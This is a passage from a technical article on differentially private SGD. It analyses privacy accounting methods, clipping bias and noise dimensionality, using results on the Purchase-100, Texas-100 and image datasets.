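(The shortcut μ²/2 + μz gives 11.0 at σ = 1 instead of 10.4.)

Reducing σ from 1 to 0.5 requires five times the privacy budget under Rényi accounting and eleven times under the approximation. For a single release, the same reduction requires only a little over twice the budget.

The formula also implies that a smaller training set needs more noise to meet the same privacy budget, because μ is proportional to 1/√n when σ, the batch size and the number of passes through the data are fixed. With 200,000 records, about as many as the full Purchase-100 table holds, σ = 1 would give an ε of about 2.7 instead of 10.4, using the same batches of 1,000 and 50 passes.

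### Where the approximation fails

To guarantee privacy, a privacy accountant must return an ε at least as large as the true one. The bell-curve approximation may return a smaller one, because it is exact only in the limit of infinitely many, ever weaker steps. Ertan and van Dijk (2026) point out in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* that the theory doesn't establish how quickly the approximation converges. The resulting ε is therefore not formally guaranteed, even when training is close to that limit.

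Rényi accounting does give a guarantee. It follows an average of the privacy loss that puts more weight on bad outcomes as a number α, called the order, increases. For a whole-number order, one step of DP-SGD costs

1/(α − 1) · ln Σ (α choose j) · (1 − q)^(α−j) · q^j · e^(j(j−1)/(2σ²)),

where j runs from 0 to α. The costs of the T steps simply add up. To convert the total into an ordinary budget, the accountant adds ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), a rule that Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, list alongside those of several other methods. It repeats this for many orders and keeps the smallest result.

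In the example with σ = 1, the best order is about 3. Each step adds 0.00726 to the privacy loss, so 1,000 steps add 7.26. The conversion adds another 5.76, for a total of 13.0. At σ = 0.5, the best order is about 1.4 and the total is 67.

Rényi accounting itself slightly overestimates ε. An estimate from the mean, spread and skew of the privacy loss puts the true ε near 11 at σ = 1 and near 60 at σ = 0.5. The approximation gives 10.4 and 116, so it is slightly too low at σ = 1 and far too high at σ = 0.5.

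The error at small σ comes from outputs that almost never occur. Most of the variance e^(1/σ²) − 1 comes from outputs near 2, which is twice the record's own shift. At σ = 1, that is two standard deviations from 0, and about 23 of 1,000 steps without the record would exceed it by chance. At σ = 0.5, it is four standard deviations away, and the expected number falls to 0.03. A typical run then contains none of the outputs that account for most of the sum's variance, so a bell curve describes the sum poorly. In this example, once σ is below about 0.35, the formula implies that random batches are less private than using all the data at every step, which is impossible.

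### The pairs reported for Purchase-100

The best published check of the approximation on a sparse table comes from Chen and Pattabiraman, who trained with Opacus, a standard DP-SGD library, and reported ε for four values of σ. If δ was 10⁻⁵, then σ = 1.7 and ε = 4 imply that q√T is about 1.44, and the approximation then predicts ε for the other three values of σ.

| σ | Reported ε | ε predicted by the approximation |
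|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 4 | 4 (used for the fit) |
| 0.9 | 10.9 | 11.5 |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | about 100 |
| 0.1 | 12,069 | about 10⁴³ |

The prediction is good at σ = 0.9, more than 50% too high at 0.5 and wildly wrong at 0.1. A cruder calculation is much more accurate at σ = 0.1. If that run lasted 200 epochs, like the one at σ = 1.7, each record appeared in about 200 batches. With so little noise, each appearance adds roughly 1/(2σ²) = 50 to the privacy loss on average. The total is then about 10,000, not far from the reported 12,069.

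These pairs show that noise falls much more slowly than the budget grows. Going from ε = 4 to ε = 62.5 multiplies the budget by almost 16 but divides the noise by only 3.4. Dividing the noise by another 5 requires a budget another 193 times larger. Even at ε = 62.5, which some readers might consider practically no privacy, σ is still 0.5, so every step adds noise of half the clipping norm.

### How loose accounting made early results worse

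The choice of accountant also changes the amount of noise, and in older work the difference was large. Jayaraman and Evans compared four accounting rules on the same models.

Naive composition adds up the budgets of the individual steps, so k steps of budget ε₀ cost kε₀. Advanced composition uses the fact that bad luck rarely strikes at every step. It charges

ε₀ · √(2k · ln(1/δ)) + k · ε₀ · (e^ε₀ − 1).

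For small ε₀, the second term is tiny, so the total grows like √k instead of k. Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) tracks the whole distribution of the privacy loss and replaces the second term with kε₀²/2. The fourth rule was Rényi accounting, as implemented in the TensorFlow Privacy library.

Each of these rules only gives an upper limit on the privacy loss. A tighter limit lets the researcher reach the same stated ε with less noise.

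The experiments used 10,000 records from a version of Purchase-100 with columns for only the 100 most frequently bought products. The two models were logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units. The experiments varied ε from 0.01 to 1,000, with δ = 10⁻⁵, a clipping norm of 1 and batches of 200, and the results are averages over five runs. The table shows the relative accuracy loss at ε = 1,000, the largest budget tested.

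| Model at ε = 1,000 | Baseline accuracy | Naive composition | Advanced composition | zCDP and Rényi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 69.5% | 11.6% | 51.3% | about 2% |
| Neural network | 60.5% | 37.2% | 70.2% | close to 0 |

With the same data, model and stated ε, the network classified about 18% of test records correctly under advanced composition and nearly matched its baseline of 60.5% under Rényi accounting. Logistic regression learned essentially nothing under naive or advanced composition until ε exceeded 100.

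Jayaraman and Evans explain that advanced composition did worse than the naive rule because it adds more noise once ε exceeds the number of training epochs. The factor e^ε₀ − 1 exceeds 1 when the per-step budget ε₀ is above 0.69, and from then on the second term alone is larger than the total under naive composition. Suppose a total budget of 1,000 has to cover 100 steps. Naive composition allows each step a budget of 10, while advanced composition allows only 1.8. Under the usual rule that noise is inversely proportional to the step's budget, advanced composition adds over five times as much noise.

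The ordering was the same on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, compressed to 50 features. Logistic regression reached a loss near zero at ε = 50 with Rényi accounting and at ε = 500 with zCDP, while naive composition needed ε = 1,000. The neural network was harder to train privately. At ε = 100, its relative loss was 90.7% under naive composition, 93.5% under advanced composition and about 24% under zCDP and Rényi accounting, and none of the four rules brought the loss to zero even at ε = 1,000. When the average gradient of a batch was clipped instead of each record's gradient, logistic regression on CIFAR-100 learned nothing useful under any rule.

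Less noise also meant less protection at the same stated budget. Jayaraman and Evans measured an attack's advantage, the share of members it flags minus the share of non-members it flags. Against the CIFAR-100 networks at ε = 1,000, the advantage was 0.034 with naive composition, 0.219 with zCDP and 0.277 with Rényi accounting. For logistic regression, Rényi accounting at ε = 10 gave about the same accuracy and leakage as naive composition at ε = 500. It is therefore hard to judge accuracy or risk from ε without knowing which accounting method was used.

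Loose accounting caused part of the apparent collapse in accuracy at large budgets in early work. In their survey, Jayaraman and Evans list a 2015 method that needed ε = 369,200 to train a network on images of handwritten digits. A year later, Abadi and colleagues reported ε = 2 for the same images. The two methods differ in other ways, but much of the improvement came from better accounting.

Accounting can't explain the losses of 13 to 29 points at ε = 4 in the 2021 and 2023 papers to the same extent. In the worked example above, Rényi accounting gives 13 when the true value is near 11, and 67 when it is near 60. Exact accounting would allow slightly less noise, but the reduction would be far smaller than the fivefold difference between naive and advanced composition.

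### Gaussian-DP against Rényi accounting

Jayaraman and colleagues later compared Rényi accounting with Gaussian-DP accounting, which sets the noise with the approximate formula for μ. They trained networks on Texas-100, a rebuilt version of Purchase-100, news articles and CIFAR-100. They found that Gaussian-DP accounting led to less accuracy loss for ε up to 10, and attributed this to its tighter analysis. Above 10, they found it hard to reduce the noise further without increasing δ, because the theorem behind the method requires each step to be highly private on its own.

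In the worked example, with q = 0.05 and T = 1,000, the formula gives σ = 0.56 at ε = 60 and σ = 0.39 at ε = 1,000, so increasing the budget nearly 17 times reduces the noise by less than a third. The noise falls this slowly mostly because the exponential in the formula overstates the privacy loss at small σ. Experiments that set their noise with this formula therefore understate how well DP-SGD can perform at very large budgets.

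The advantage below ε = 10 may also be overstated. Part of it is real, because Rényi accounting is conservative. But the approximation can understate ε, as it does at σ = 1 in the example, and then a model trained with a stated budget of 10 has used a larger one.

### A lower bound on the noise

Better accounting can remove only the noise that isn't required for the privacy guarantee. Ertan and van Dijk proved in January 2026 that some noise is unavoidable. They considered a single epoch in which the records are shuffled and split into M batches, so each record appears in exactly one. They assumed the standard worst-case attacker, who sees every noisy update and the batch sizes, and knows the sum of the clipped gradients in each batch for all records except the target. Subtracting that sum from each update leaves noise, plus the target record's clipped gradient in one unknown update if the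 record was used.

This attacker can flag the record whenever the largest of the M remaining values exceeds 1/σ. If the record was used, the value from its own round exceeds 1/σ half the time, so the test catches at least half of the members. If it wasn't used, all M values are pure noise, and the probability of a false alarm is at most 1/√(4π ln M) whenever 1/σ is at least √(2 ln M). For M = 100, that bound is about 13%.

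The theorem turns this into a choice between two conditions. Either

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M),

or the attacker's error curve lies at least (1/√8) · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M)) away from the line that describes random guessing. The largest possible distance is 1/√2, so the second condition means a substantial loss of privacy. With independently sampled batches the threshold for σ is the same and the minimum distance is about 37% smaller.

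For 20,000 records in batches of 200, the threshold is σ = 0.33. More data hardly lowers it, because it depends on M only through the square root of a logarithm. Ertan and van Dijk calculate a threshold of 0.24 for the ImageNet photo collection and 0.17 for a dataset of 5.8 billion captioned images, both in batches of 256.

They also trained image and text models with σ at the threshold and found large accuracy losses. After 25 epochs with batches of 512, a CIFAR-10 network reached 61.9% accuracy instead of 79.5%. However, they had tuned most of the training settings without noise and weren't aiming for the best private accuracy. They also tested no tabular data.

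The bound is much less restrictive at the large budgets where the tabular losses are puzzling. Ertan and van Dijk converted the minimum distance into ordinary budgets for a dataset of 100 million records and found that a σ below the threshold implies an ε of at least about 1 with shuffling and about 0.6 with independent sampling. The theorem therefore rules out combining very low noise with a strong guarantee, but it sets no minimum σ for budgets of 8 or 60, which already allow more privacy loss than that.

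Their paper also points out that most DP-SGD implementations shuffle the records, because that is faster, but calculate ε as if each record had joined each batch independently. Earlier work it cites shows that shuffling can give weaker guarantees. If an experiment did this, its true ε may be larger than the one it reports, and accounting for the shuffling would require even more noise for the same budget.

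## What clipping does to the gradient

DP-SGD can lose accuracy even without noise, because clipping also changes the gradient. Chen and Pattabiraman trained networks on Purchase-100 with three clipping norms (1, 5 and 10) and four noise multipliers (0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9). They report the accuracy drop for three of the twelve combinations in their discussion. The last row of the table adds their main result at ε = 4.

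| σ | ε | C | Accuracy drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no guarantee | 10 | under 1 |
| 0 | no guarantee | 1 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 1 | 13.6 |
| 1.7 | 4 | 1 | 26.8 |

(They don't restate the clipping norm for the run at σ = 0.5, but they present it as the run at C = 1 with noise added.)

Clipping at C = 1 therefore lowers accuracy by 8 points on its own, while clipping at C = 10 has almost no effect. The difference depends on the length of the per-sample gradients, which is easy to calculate exactly for a simple classifier.

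### The gradient of one sparse record

The simplest classifier for a table with many classes is a single softmax layer, which has one weight for each pair of a class and a feature. The score z_j of class j is the sum of the record's features, each multiplied by that class's weight for it, z_j = Σ w_ji · x_i. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, ŷ_j = e^(z_j) / Σ e^(z_m), and the loss is −ln ŷ for the true class.

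Let y_j be 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Differentiating the loss with respect to a score gives ŷ_j − y_j, the predicted minus the true probability. The score z_j changes by x_i for each unit of change in the weight w_ji, so the gradient for that weight is

(ŷ_j − y_j) · x_i.

To get the length of the whole gradient, square these terms, add them up over all classes and features, and take the square root. The sum splits into a product, which leaves

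‖g‖ = ‖ŷ − y‖ · ‖x‖ = √k · ‖ŷ − y‖,

because a binary record with k active features has length √k. (A constant term for each class acts like one more feature that is always active, and changes k to k + 1.)

The prediction error ‖ŷ − y‖ ranges from 0 for a perfect prediction to √2 (about 1.41) when the model puts all its probability on one wrong class. At the start of training, when each of 100 classes gets a probability of 1%, it is 0.995.

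| Active features k | Prediction error | Gradient length | Share left at C = 1 | Share left at C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 25 | 1 | 5 | 20% | 100% |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 10% | 100% |
| 400 | 1 | 20 | 5% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

At C = 1, clipping shrinks the gradient of a badly predicted record with 100 active features tenfold. The record is clipped until its error falls to 0.1, which requires the model to give the true class a probability of at least 90%. A record with 4 active features is clipped only until its error falls to 0.5, when the true class has a probability of roughly 50% to 65%.

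Networks with hidden layers behave similarly. The gradient of each layer's weights is the product of the layer's input and an error signal passed back from the output, so its length is again the product of their lengths. The first layer's input is the record itself, so the factor √k appears again. DP-SGD usually clips the gradients of all layers together as a single vector, so a long gradient in the first layer also shrinks the updates to the other layers.

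Clipping does harm when it shrinks some gradients more than others. It shrinks the gradients of records with many active features or large errors the most, so the average of the clipped gradients points in a different direction from the true average. If clipping instead made every gradient ten times shorter, a learning rate ten times higher would undo the effect, at least without noise.

### How clipping moves the solution

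Suppose 100 customers bought the same 100 products, and 90 are in class A and 10 in class B. The model can't distinguish them, so its best prediction for each is a 10% probability of class B.

If the model gives class B a probability of q, each class A customer has a gradient of length 14.1 · q, and each class B customer has one of length 14.1 · (1 − q) in the opposite direction. The gradients cancel when 90q = 10(1 − q), so ordinary training reaches q = 0.1.

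With C = 1, they no longer cancel at that point. The class A gradients have length 1.41 and the class B gradients have length 12.7, and clipping cuts both to 1. The 90 customers in class A now outweigh the 10 in class B by nine to one, so training pushes q down. It stops when the class A gradients are short enough for their sum to match the ten clipped gradients from class B:

90 · 14.1 · q = 10 · 1, so q = 0.008.

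Even without added noise, the model ends up giving class B a probability of 0.8% instead of 10%. Adding more customers in the same proportions or lowering the learning rate wouldn't change this.

Accuracy doesn't suffer in this example, because the model predicts class A either way. It can suffer when records of different lengths share a feature. For example, a certain product might have 100 buyers. Sixty of them bought 100 products each and belong to class B, and the other 40 bought 4 products each and belong to class A. The model starts by giving both classes a 50% probability, so before clipping, each customer raises the product's weight for their own class by 0.5 times the learning rate. That adds up to 30 times the learning rate for class B and 20 times for class A, so the product correctly becomes a sign of class B.

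Clipping at C = 1 divides the long records' gradients by 7.1 and the short records' gradients by 1.4. The totals become 4.2 for class B and 14.1 for class A, so the first step wrongly makes the product a sign of class A. Later steps may compensate, because the model can also learn from the long records' 99 other active features.

### When the distortion cancels out

Clipping bias is the systematic difference between the average clipped gradient and the true average gradient. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) illustrates it with three numbers, −3, −3 and 9. The x with the smallest average squared distance to them is their mean, 1. At x = 1 the three gradients are 4, 4 and −8. Clipping at C = 1 turns them into 1, 1 and −1, whose average is 1/3, so training moves x away from the correct answer.

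Clipped gradient descent settles at x = −2.5, where the clipped gradients of 0.5, 0.5 and −1 sum to zero. For any C up to 8, it settles at −3 + C/2. As C shrinks, this point moves from the mean of the data towards the median, and the outlier 9 has less influence.

Small clipping norms often work well in practice, however, and Chen and colleagues wanted to explain why. They write each per-sample gradient as the true average gradient G plus a deviation. When the deviations are symmetric, each is as likely as its exact opposite. The per-sample gradients then form opposite pairs of equal length at the optimum, where G is zero. Clipping shortens both members of a pair equally, so they still cancel and the optimum stays where it was.

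Away from the optimum, the members of a pair no longer cancel, but their clipped sum never points against G. From this the paper derives a minimum rate of progress. When G is no longer than ¾C, the inner product of the average clipped gradient with G is at least

‖G‖² · P(deviation shorter than C/4).

When G is longer, ¾C · ‖G‖ replaces ‖G‖². Training can therefore head the right way even if clipping shortens almost every gradient.

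The probability in this formula severely limits the guarantee on sparse tables. If C = 1 and most gradients have a length near 10, hardly any deviation is shorter than 0.25, so the guaranteed progress is close to zero. Actual progress may be better, but it can also stop completely, as another of their examples shows. With two data points, −3 and 3, the gradients are symmetric around the optimum at 0. But at C = 1, the clipped gradients are 1 and −1 everywhere between −2 and 2, so they cancel and training can get stuck at any point in that range.

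Symmetry isn't necessary. Deviations that tend to point towards the true gradient speed up training, and a large group of well-classified records whose gradients scatter evenly around zero adds no bias.

To see whether real gradients are symmetric, Chen and colleagues trained small image networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 with C = 1 and σ = 1.1. They projected the per-sample gradients onto random two-dimensional planes. The plots were lopsided before training and became more symmetric over the epochs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such plots can't prove symmetry in the full space. Both datasets also consist of images in ten classes rather than tabular data.

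The per-record gradients of a 100-class softmax layer are very far from symmetric at the start of training. If the classes are equally common, the weight between one class and a feature unrelated to it has a gradient of 0.01 for 99% of the records with that feature and −0.99 for the other 1%. These average to zero only because a few large values cancel many small ones, and clipping easily disturbs that cancellation. The symmetry argument is therefore of little use early in training on Purchase-100 or Texas-100.

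### A bias that no learning rate removes

Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, calculated how large the bias can get without assuming symmetry. They assume only that the per-sample gradients have a limited spread v, meaning that their mean squared distance from the average gradient is at most v². They prove that clipped training can bring the length of the true gradient down to the order of

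min(v, v²/C),

but in general no further. For the squared length, the bound is min(v², v⁴/C²).

At the true optimum, the average gradient is zero. Clipping shortens every gradient longer than C by ‖g‖ − C and leaves the rest unchanged. Because (‖g‖ − 2C)² can't be negative, the removed length is at most ‖g‖²/(4C). The average of ‖g‖² at the optimum is at most v², so the average clipped gradient has a length of at most v²/(4C). Its length also can't exceed v, since clipping never lengthens a gradient. Raising C therefore hardly improves the bound while C is below v, and above v, doubling C halves it.

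Koloskova and colleagues also construct a problem in which the bias is this large. About 7% of the records have their optimum at one point and the other 93% at another. For a suitable distance between the two points, clipped training with C up to 2v can converge only to points where the true gradient has a length of at least v/12.

A smaller learning rate or a larger batch reduces the random error from sampling batches. Neither reduces the bias from clipping, because DP-SGD clips each record's gradient before averaging. If it clipped only the average over the whole dataset, clipping would change the length of each update but not its direction, so training would be slower at first but would still reach the optimum.

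Koloskova and colleagues trained logistic regression without privacy noise on w1a, a table of web pages described by 300 sparse binary keyword columns. When they trained on one record at a time, smaller learning rates brought the gradient closer to zero only if they didn't clip each record's gradient. Clipped training never quite matched ordinary training at the small clipping norms tested. When they clipped only the full average gradient, training reached a gradient length of 0.001 reasonably well at every clipping norm except the smallest, 0.0001. The table had only two classes, and they measured gradient length rather than accuracy.

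Letting C grow during training would remove the bias, but the privacy noise would grow with it. *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD* (Vatan Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier proofs of exact convergence need C to increase with the number of steps, roughly as the square root of that number when the gradients have finite variance. The paper proves that with a fixed C, training reaches only a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on both the clipping bias and the privacy noise.

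### Lasting bias or unfinished training

The theory doesn't prove that a permanent bias caused the 8.2-point loss on Purchase-100. The value v bounds the spread at every setting of the parameters, but the actual spread can become much smaller. If a network fits every training record almost perfectly, its prediction errors are close to zero, so the gradients are shorter than C and clipping has no effect. The ordinary Purchase-100 network classified 99.4% of its training records correctly, so there is such a solution, or one close to it.

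The clipped network may run out of training steps before it reaches a good solution. Without noise, clipping limits each step to a length of ηC, where η is the learning rate and C is the clipping norm, so covering a distance R takes at least R/(ηC) steps. At the same learning rate, lowering C from 10 to 1 can make training up to ten times slower.

Another result from Chen and Pattabiraman shows that unfinished training could reduce accuracy this much. When they stopped ordinary training on Purchase-100 after 15 epochs, test accuracy was 68.6%, about 12 points below that of the fully trained network. Their best attack identified 0.67% of the early-stopped network's members at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the same share as for the network clipped at C = 1 without noise, which had about 72.7% accuracy. This similarity doesn't prove that the two networks lost accuracy for the same reason. A longer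 run at C = 1 with a higher learning rate would help distinguish slow training from a permanent bias, because it would recover only the accuracy lost to slow training.

### Why a larger clipping norm doesn't solve the problem

Without noise, clipping at C = 10 lowered accuracy by less than a point. At a given privacy budget, however, the noise is proportional to C, so raising C from 1 to 10 reduces the accuracy lost to clipping but makes the noise ten times larger.

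The table shows what this does to two records with gradients of length 2 and 20 when σ = 0.5.

| C | Short gradient after clipping | Long gradient after clipping | Noise per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 20 | 10 |

At C = 1 and C = 2, both gradients are twice as large as the noise. At C = 20, the long gradient is still twice as large as the noise, but the short one is only a fifth as large. Raising C never increases a record's gradient relative to the noise, because a clipped gradient has length C and its ratio to the noise is always 1/σ. A larger C only restores the correct proportions between records, and it does so by making the shorter gradients smaller relative to the noise.

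Once the clipping threshold C is below the length of every gradient, lowering it further shrinks the gradients and the noise equally, which only has the same effect as lowering the learning rate.

*Private training in quantum machine learning* (2026) measures the trade-off by the mean squared distance between the private update and the true gradient. For DP-SGD this is approximately

V/B + pσ²C²/B² + b²,

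where V is the variance of the clipped gradients, B the batch size, p the number of parameters and b the length of the clipping bias. Larger batches reduce the sampling error and the noise, but not the bias. Raising C reduces b and increases the noise term with the square of C.

How much bias a larger C removes depends on how much gradient lengths vary across records. *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* (2025) analyzes a simpler case, in which the algorithm clips each record's loss, a single number. If the losses follow a normal distribution, clipping at their mean lowers the average by 0.4 standard deviations, while clipping two standard deviations above the mean lowers it by less than 0.01. A moderate increase in the threshold therefore removes nearly all the bias for values like these. If a few records have far longer gradients than the rest, as can happen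 on a table where some people have many more active features than others, the threshold has to rise much further to do the same.

A large C can sharply reduce accuracy once noise is added. Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025), in *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning*, fine-tuned the pretrained language model RoBERTa to classify film reviews as positive or negative. After 150 steps of DP-SGD, accuracy was 89.9% at C = 0.1 and 89.5% at C = 1, but still only 50.9% at C = 10, about what guessing would give.

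The clipping norm at which the bias starts to matter also varies a lot between tasks. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025), which describes private language models for the SwiftKey keyboard, includes training runs without noise at several clipping norms. Only norms below 0.001 harmed training, and raising the norm above 0.1 barely helped. On Purchase-100, a C of 1 already lowers accuracy considerably, although unfinished training may account for part of the loss.

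The best trade-off between noise and clipping bias also changes with the privacy budget. *Curvature-Aware Clipping* (2026) proposes a version of DP-SGD with an adjustable setting that suppresses noise but increases clipping bias. On image data, a high value of this setting did relatively well at small ε, but the bias slowed convergence as ε increased. A clipping norm that suits ε = 1 may therefore be too small for ε = 60, and a researcher who keeps it fixed would then underestimate how much accuracy a larger budget can recover.

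### Whether clipping or noise does more damage

Watson, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Inference and Interference*, tested clipping and noise separately and found that clipping reduced accuracy more. They trained ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10, once with clipping at C = 1 and no noise, and once with noise at σ = 2.4 and no clipping. Together these settings would give ε = 1. The network with only noise reached the same final accuracy as ordinary training, while the network with only clipping did significantly worse. This differs from what Ertan and van Dijk describe as a common finding, that noise is one of the main reasons DP-SGD loses accuracy.

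One explanation is that ordinary training can recover from noise. When noise moves the parameters to a point where the loss is higher, the gradients there are larger and move the parameters back. Clipping limits the size of this correction, so the errors from the noise persist. In a test of five training steps on a fixed batch, clipping and noise each slowed the improvement in the loss, and the combination did much worse than either alone.

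Watson and colleagues also found that the end of training matters more than the beginning. They switched between ordinary training and DP-SGD partway through, at a budget of about ε = 7. Networks that finished with DP-SGD had higher losses than those that finished with ordinary training, which reached similarly low losses whichever method they started with.

They also derive a bound that suggests why clipping might be especially harmful late in training. Let R be the mean squared distance of the per-sample gradients from their average, divided by the squared length of that average. If every per-sample gradient is longer than C, the average clipped gradient's component along the true gradient is at least C(1 − R/2). Near an optimum, the average gradient becomes very short. Unless the per-sample gradients shrink just as fast, R exceeds 2 and the bound no longer guarantees progress.

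By contrast, Dadsetan and Rudzicz found that adding noise to clipping made language-model training worse. They compared clipping alone with clipping plus noise at C = 0.1, 1 and 10, and with an automatic clipping rule. In all four cases, noise raised the validation loss at each of the eight checkpoints in a 400-step run, most of all within the first 100 steps. At C = 10, the final loss was about the same with and without noise, so noise had mainly slowed training. For some other combinations of model and task, a substantial gap remained at the end. Dadsetan and Rudzicz do not attribute all of the final loss in accuracy to noise, since clipping may also contribute.

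More recent results show a larger effect of noise on final accuracy. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares clipped training with and without noise for ε = 5 on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Adding the noise lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 47.4% for LLaMA-3.2-1B, from 86.3% to 73.8% for Gemma-2-2B, and from 63.9% to 32.4% for VaultGemma-1B. VaultGemma's accuracy with noise is no better than guessing among the three possible answers.

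These findings can be reconciled because the experiments tested noise on different gradients. Watson and colleagues added noise to unclipped gradients. They report that most per-sample gradients in DP-SGD are longer than C throughout training, so noise sized for C = 1 was small relative to the unclipped gradients. The language-model experiments measured the effect of the same noise in DP-SGD, where it does far more damage because clipping has already shortened the gradients.

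Watson and colleagues compared clipping and noise at a given learning rate. Because clipping makes every step shorter, a higher rate might have recovered part of the loss that they attribute to clipping. The language models also started from pretrained parameters, which already work well for related tasks, so they may have needed fewer and smaller corrections than an image network trained from scratch.

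On Purchase-100, clipping alone lowers accuracy by 8.2 points with C = 1. Noise lowers it by another 5.4 points at ε = 62.5 and 18.6 points at ε = 4. Clipping therefore accounts for about 60% of the loss at the larger budget and 31% at the smaller one. These shares apply only to C = 1 and the training settings that Chen and Pattabiraman used. A higher learning rate or a different clipping norm could change them.

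Clipping helps explain why accuracy remains low even at budgets that offer almost no formal protection. A larger budget reduces the noise multiplier σ, but if the clipping norm C stays at 1, the 8.2 points lost to clipping remain. Recovering them requires raising C, which adds noise back. At σ = 0.1, for example, C = 10 produces the same noise per coordinate as C = 1 does at σ = 1. On Purchase-100, however, σ = 0.1 corresponds to an ε of about 12,000.

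## When the number of parameters makes the noise worse

DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter's gradient, but clipping limits each record's whole gradient to length C, however many parameters there are. A bigger network therefore gets more total noise but no more signal. *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (Zhang, 2026) calls this the root cause of DP-SGD's poor results with large models. *Balancing Utility and Privacy* (Jiang, Hasan et al., 2025) also treats noise with as many dimensions as the gradient as a problem, and projects the gradient into fewer dimensions to reduce it. On sparse tables, though, the extra noise explains less of the accuracy loss than its size suggests.

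### The length of the noise

After the division by the batch size B, each coordinate of the gradient carries noise with standard deviation σC/B. The squares of p such values add up to about pσ²C²/B², so the length of the noise vector is about

σC√p/B.

A Texas-100 network with two hidden layers of 256 units has 1,671,268 parameters, about 1.58 million of them in the first layer. With σ = 0.5 and B = 500, the noise is about 1.3C long. The average clipped gradient is at most C long, so the noise is longer than the signal, possibly by a large factor. The average reaches C only if all the gradients in the batch point the same way. If the 500 gradients were at right angles to each other, their average would be at most 0.045C long. A Purchase-100 network with the same hidden layers has about 245,000 parameters, and its noise is 0.5C long.

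But the noise is spread over 1.67 million directions. Along any single direction chosen in advance, such as that of the true gradient, its standard deviation is only σC/B, or 0.001C. The noise also partly cancels over time, because over T steps the accumulated noise grows by a factor of √T, while the accumulated gradient grows by a factor of T if its direction and size stay the same.

A criterion from Zhang shows how misleading the total length of the noise can be. Suppose training updates only m of the p coordinates and freezes the rest. Zhang calculates that this brings a single step closer to the clipped gradient if the squared length of the discarded part of the gradient is less than (p − m)σ²C²/B². In the Texas-100 example, the noise has a squared length of 1.67C² and the gradient one of at most C², so freezing every weight meets the criterion, even though the network would then learn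 nothing. Zhang presents the criterion only as a guide to a single step.

Zhang also tested the idea on images by training all the weights privately for a while, then only some of them. On CIFAR-10 this raised accuracy over ordinary DP-SGD by 9.2 points at ε = 1 and 4.4 points at ε = 8. On two easier image datasets the gain was at most 1.4 points. Choosing the weights at random produced most of the CIFAR-10 gain, which seems to support the idea that fewer noisy coordinates are better.

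Another of Zhang's results suggests that most of the gain came from something in the two-phase procedure other than having fewer noisy coordinates. In single runs at ε = 8, ordinary DP-SGD reached 68.5% accuracy, a network that kept updating a random 20% of its weights reached 71.9%, and one that kept updating 80% reached 72.4%. If fewer noisy coordinates explained the gain, it should have been much smaller with 80% of the weights still being updated.

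The results on tabular data don't fit the usual explanation well either. Tang and colleagues used the same layers for both of their tabular datasets, which gives about 1.3 million parameters on Purchase-100 and 7 million on Texas-100. At equal σ and B, the noise vector would be 2.3 times as long on Texas-100. Yet Texas-100 lost less accuracy than Purchase-100 at ε = 4, both in absolute terms and relative to its baseline. This isn't a clean test, but a strong effect of the number of parameters should have shown up.

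### A worst case where size matters

There are problems for which no private algorithm can avoid a cost that grows with p. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved that for every (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm with δ well below 1/n, there is a dataset on which the average training loss exceeds the minimum by an amount of the order of

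min(1, √p/(nε))

with a probability of at least one third. (They state the bound for the summed loss, which is n times larger.) The theorem concerns convex losses whose per-sample gradients have length at most 1, and parameters confined to a ball of fixed size. For other gradient lengths and ball sizes, the bound is multiplied by both.

In the hard example, each record x is a list of p entries, each either 1/√p or −1/√p. Its loss at parameters θ is −⟨θ, x⟩, where ⟨θ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The best θ points in the direction of the average record, so training amounts to estimating p column averages at once.

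A rough argument shows why this is hard to do privately. Suppose an algorithm publishes the averages, and an attacker takes their dot product with a known person's record. If that person is in the data, their own record contributes 1/n to the result, because it has length 1. Hiding this contribution requires noise of order 1/(nε) in the direction of the record. The algorithm has to protect every possible record, so it needs that much noise in all p directions, for a total length of order √p/(nε). The formal proof uses fingerprinting codes, which are datasets built so that any sufficiently accurate list of averages reveals at least one contributor.

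Bassily and colleagues also show that noisy gradient descent achieves this error up to logarithmic factors. A better algorithm can't remove the factor √p for all datasets, but it could for some. In the hard example, all p entries of every record are non-zero, whereas a sparse record, such as a shopping history, has only a few non-zero entries.

For the Texas-100 network above, with 15,000 records and ε = 8, √p/(nε) is 0.011. This number can't be converted into points of accuracy, because the theorem leaves out a constant factor and its units of loss depend on the gradient length and the size of the ball.

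### Why a linear model's scores don't depend on p

For a sparse table, it is more useful to ask how much noise reaches the model's predictions. In the single softmax layer described earlier, a class's score is the sum of its weights for the record's active features. One training step adds noise with standard deviation ησC/B to every weight, where η is the learning rate. A record with k active features uses k weights for each class, so the noise in each of its scores has standard deviation

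√k · ησC/B.

The noise in a class score depends on the length of the record, which is √k for k active features, but not on p. The weights of inactive features are just as noisy, but the model multiplies them by zero. On Texas-100 the layer has 617,000 weights, and a record with 100 active features uses 100 of them per class. Adding a million all-zero columns would make the noise vector much longer without changing the scores.

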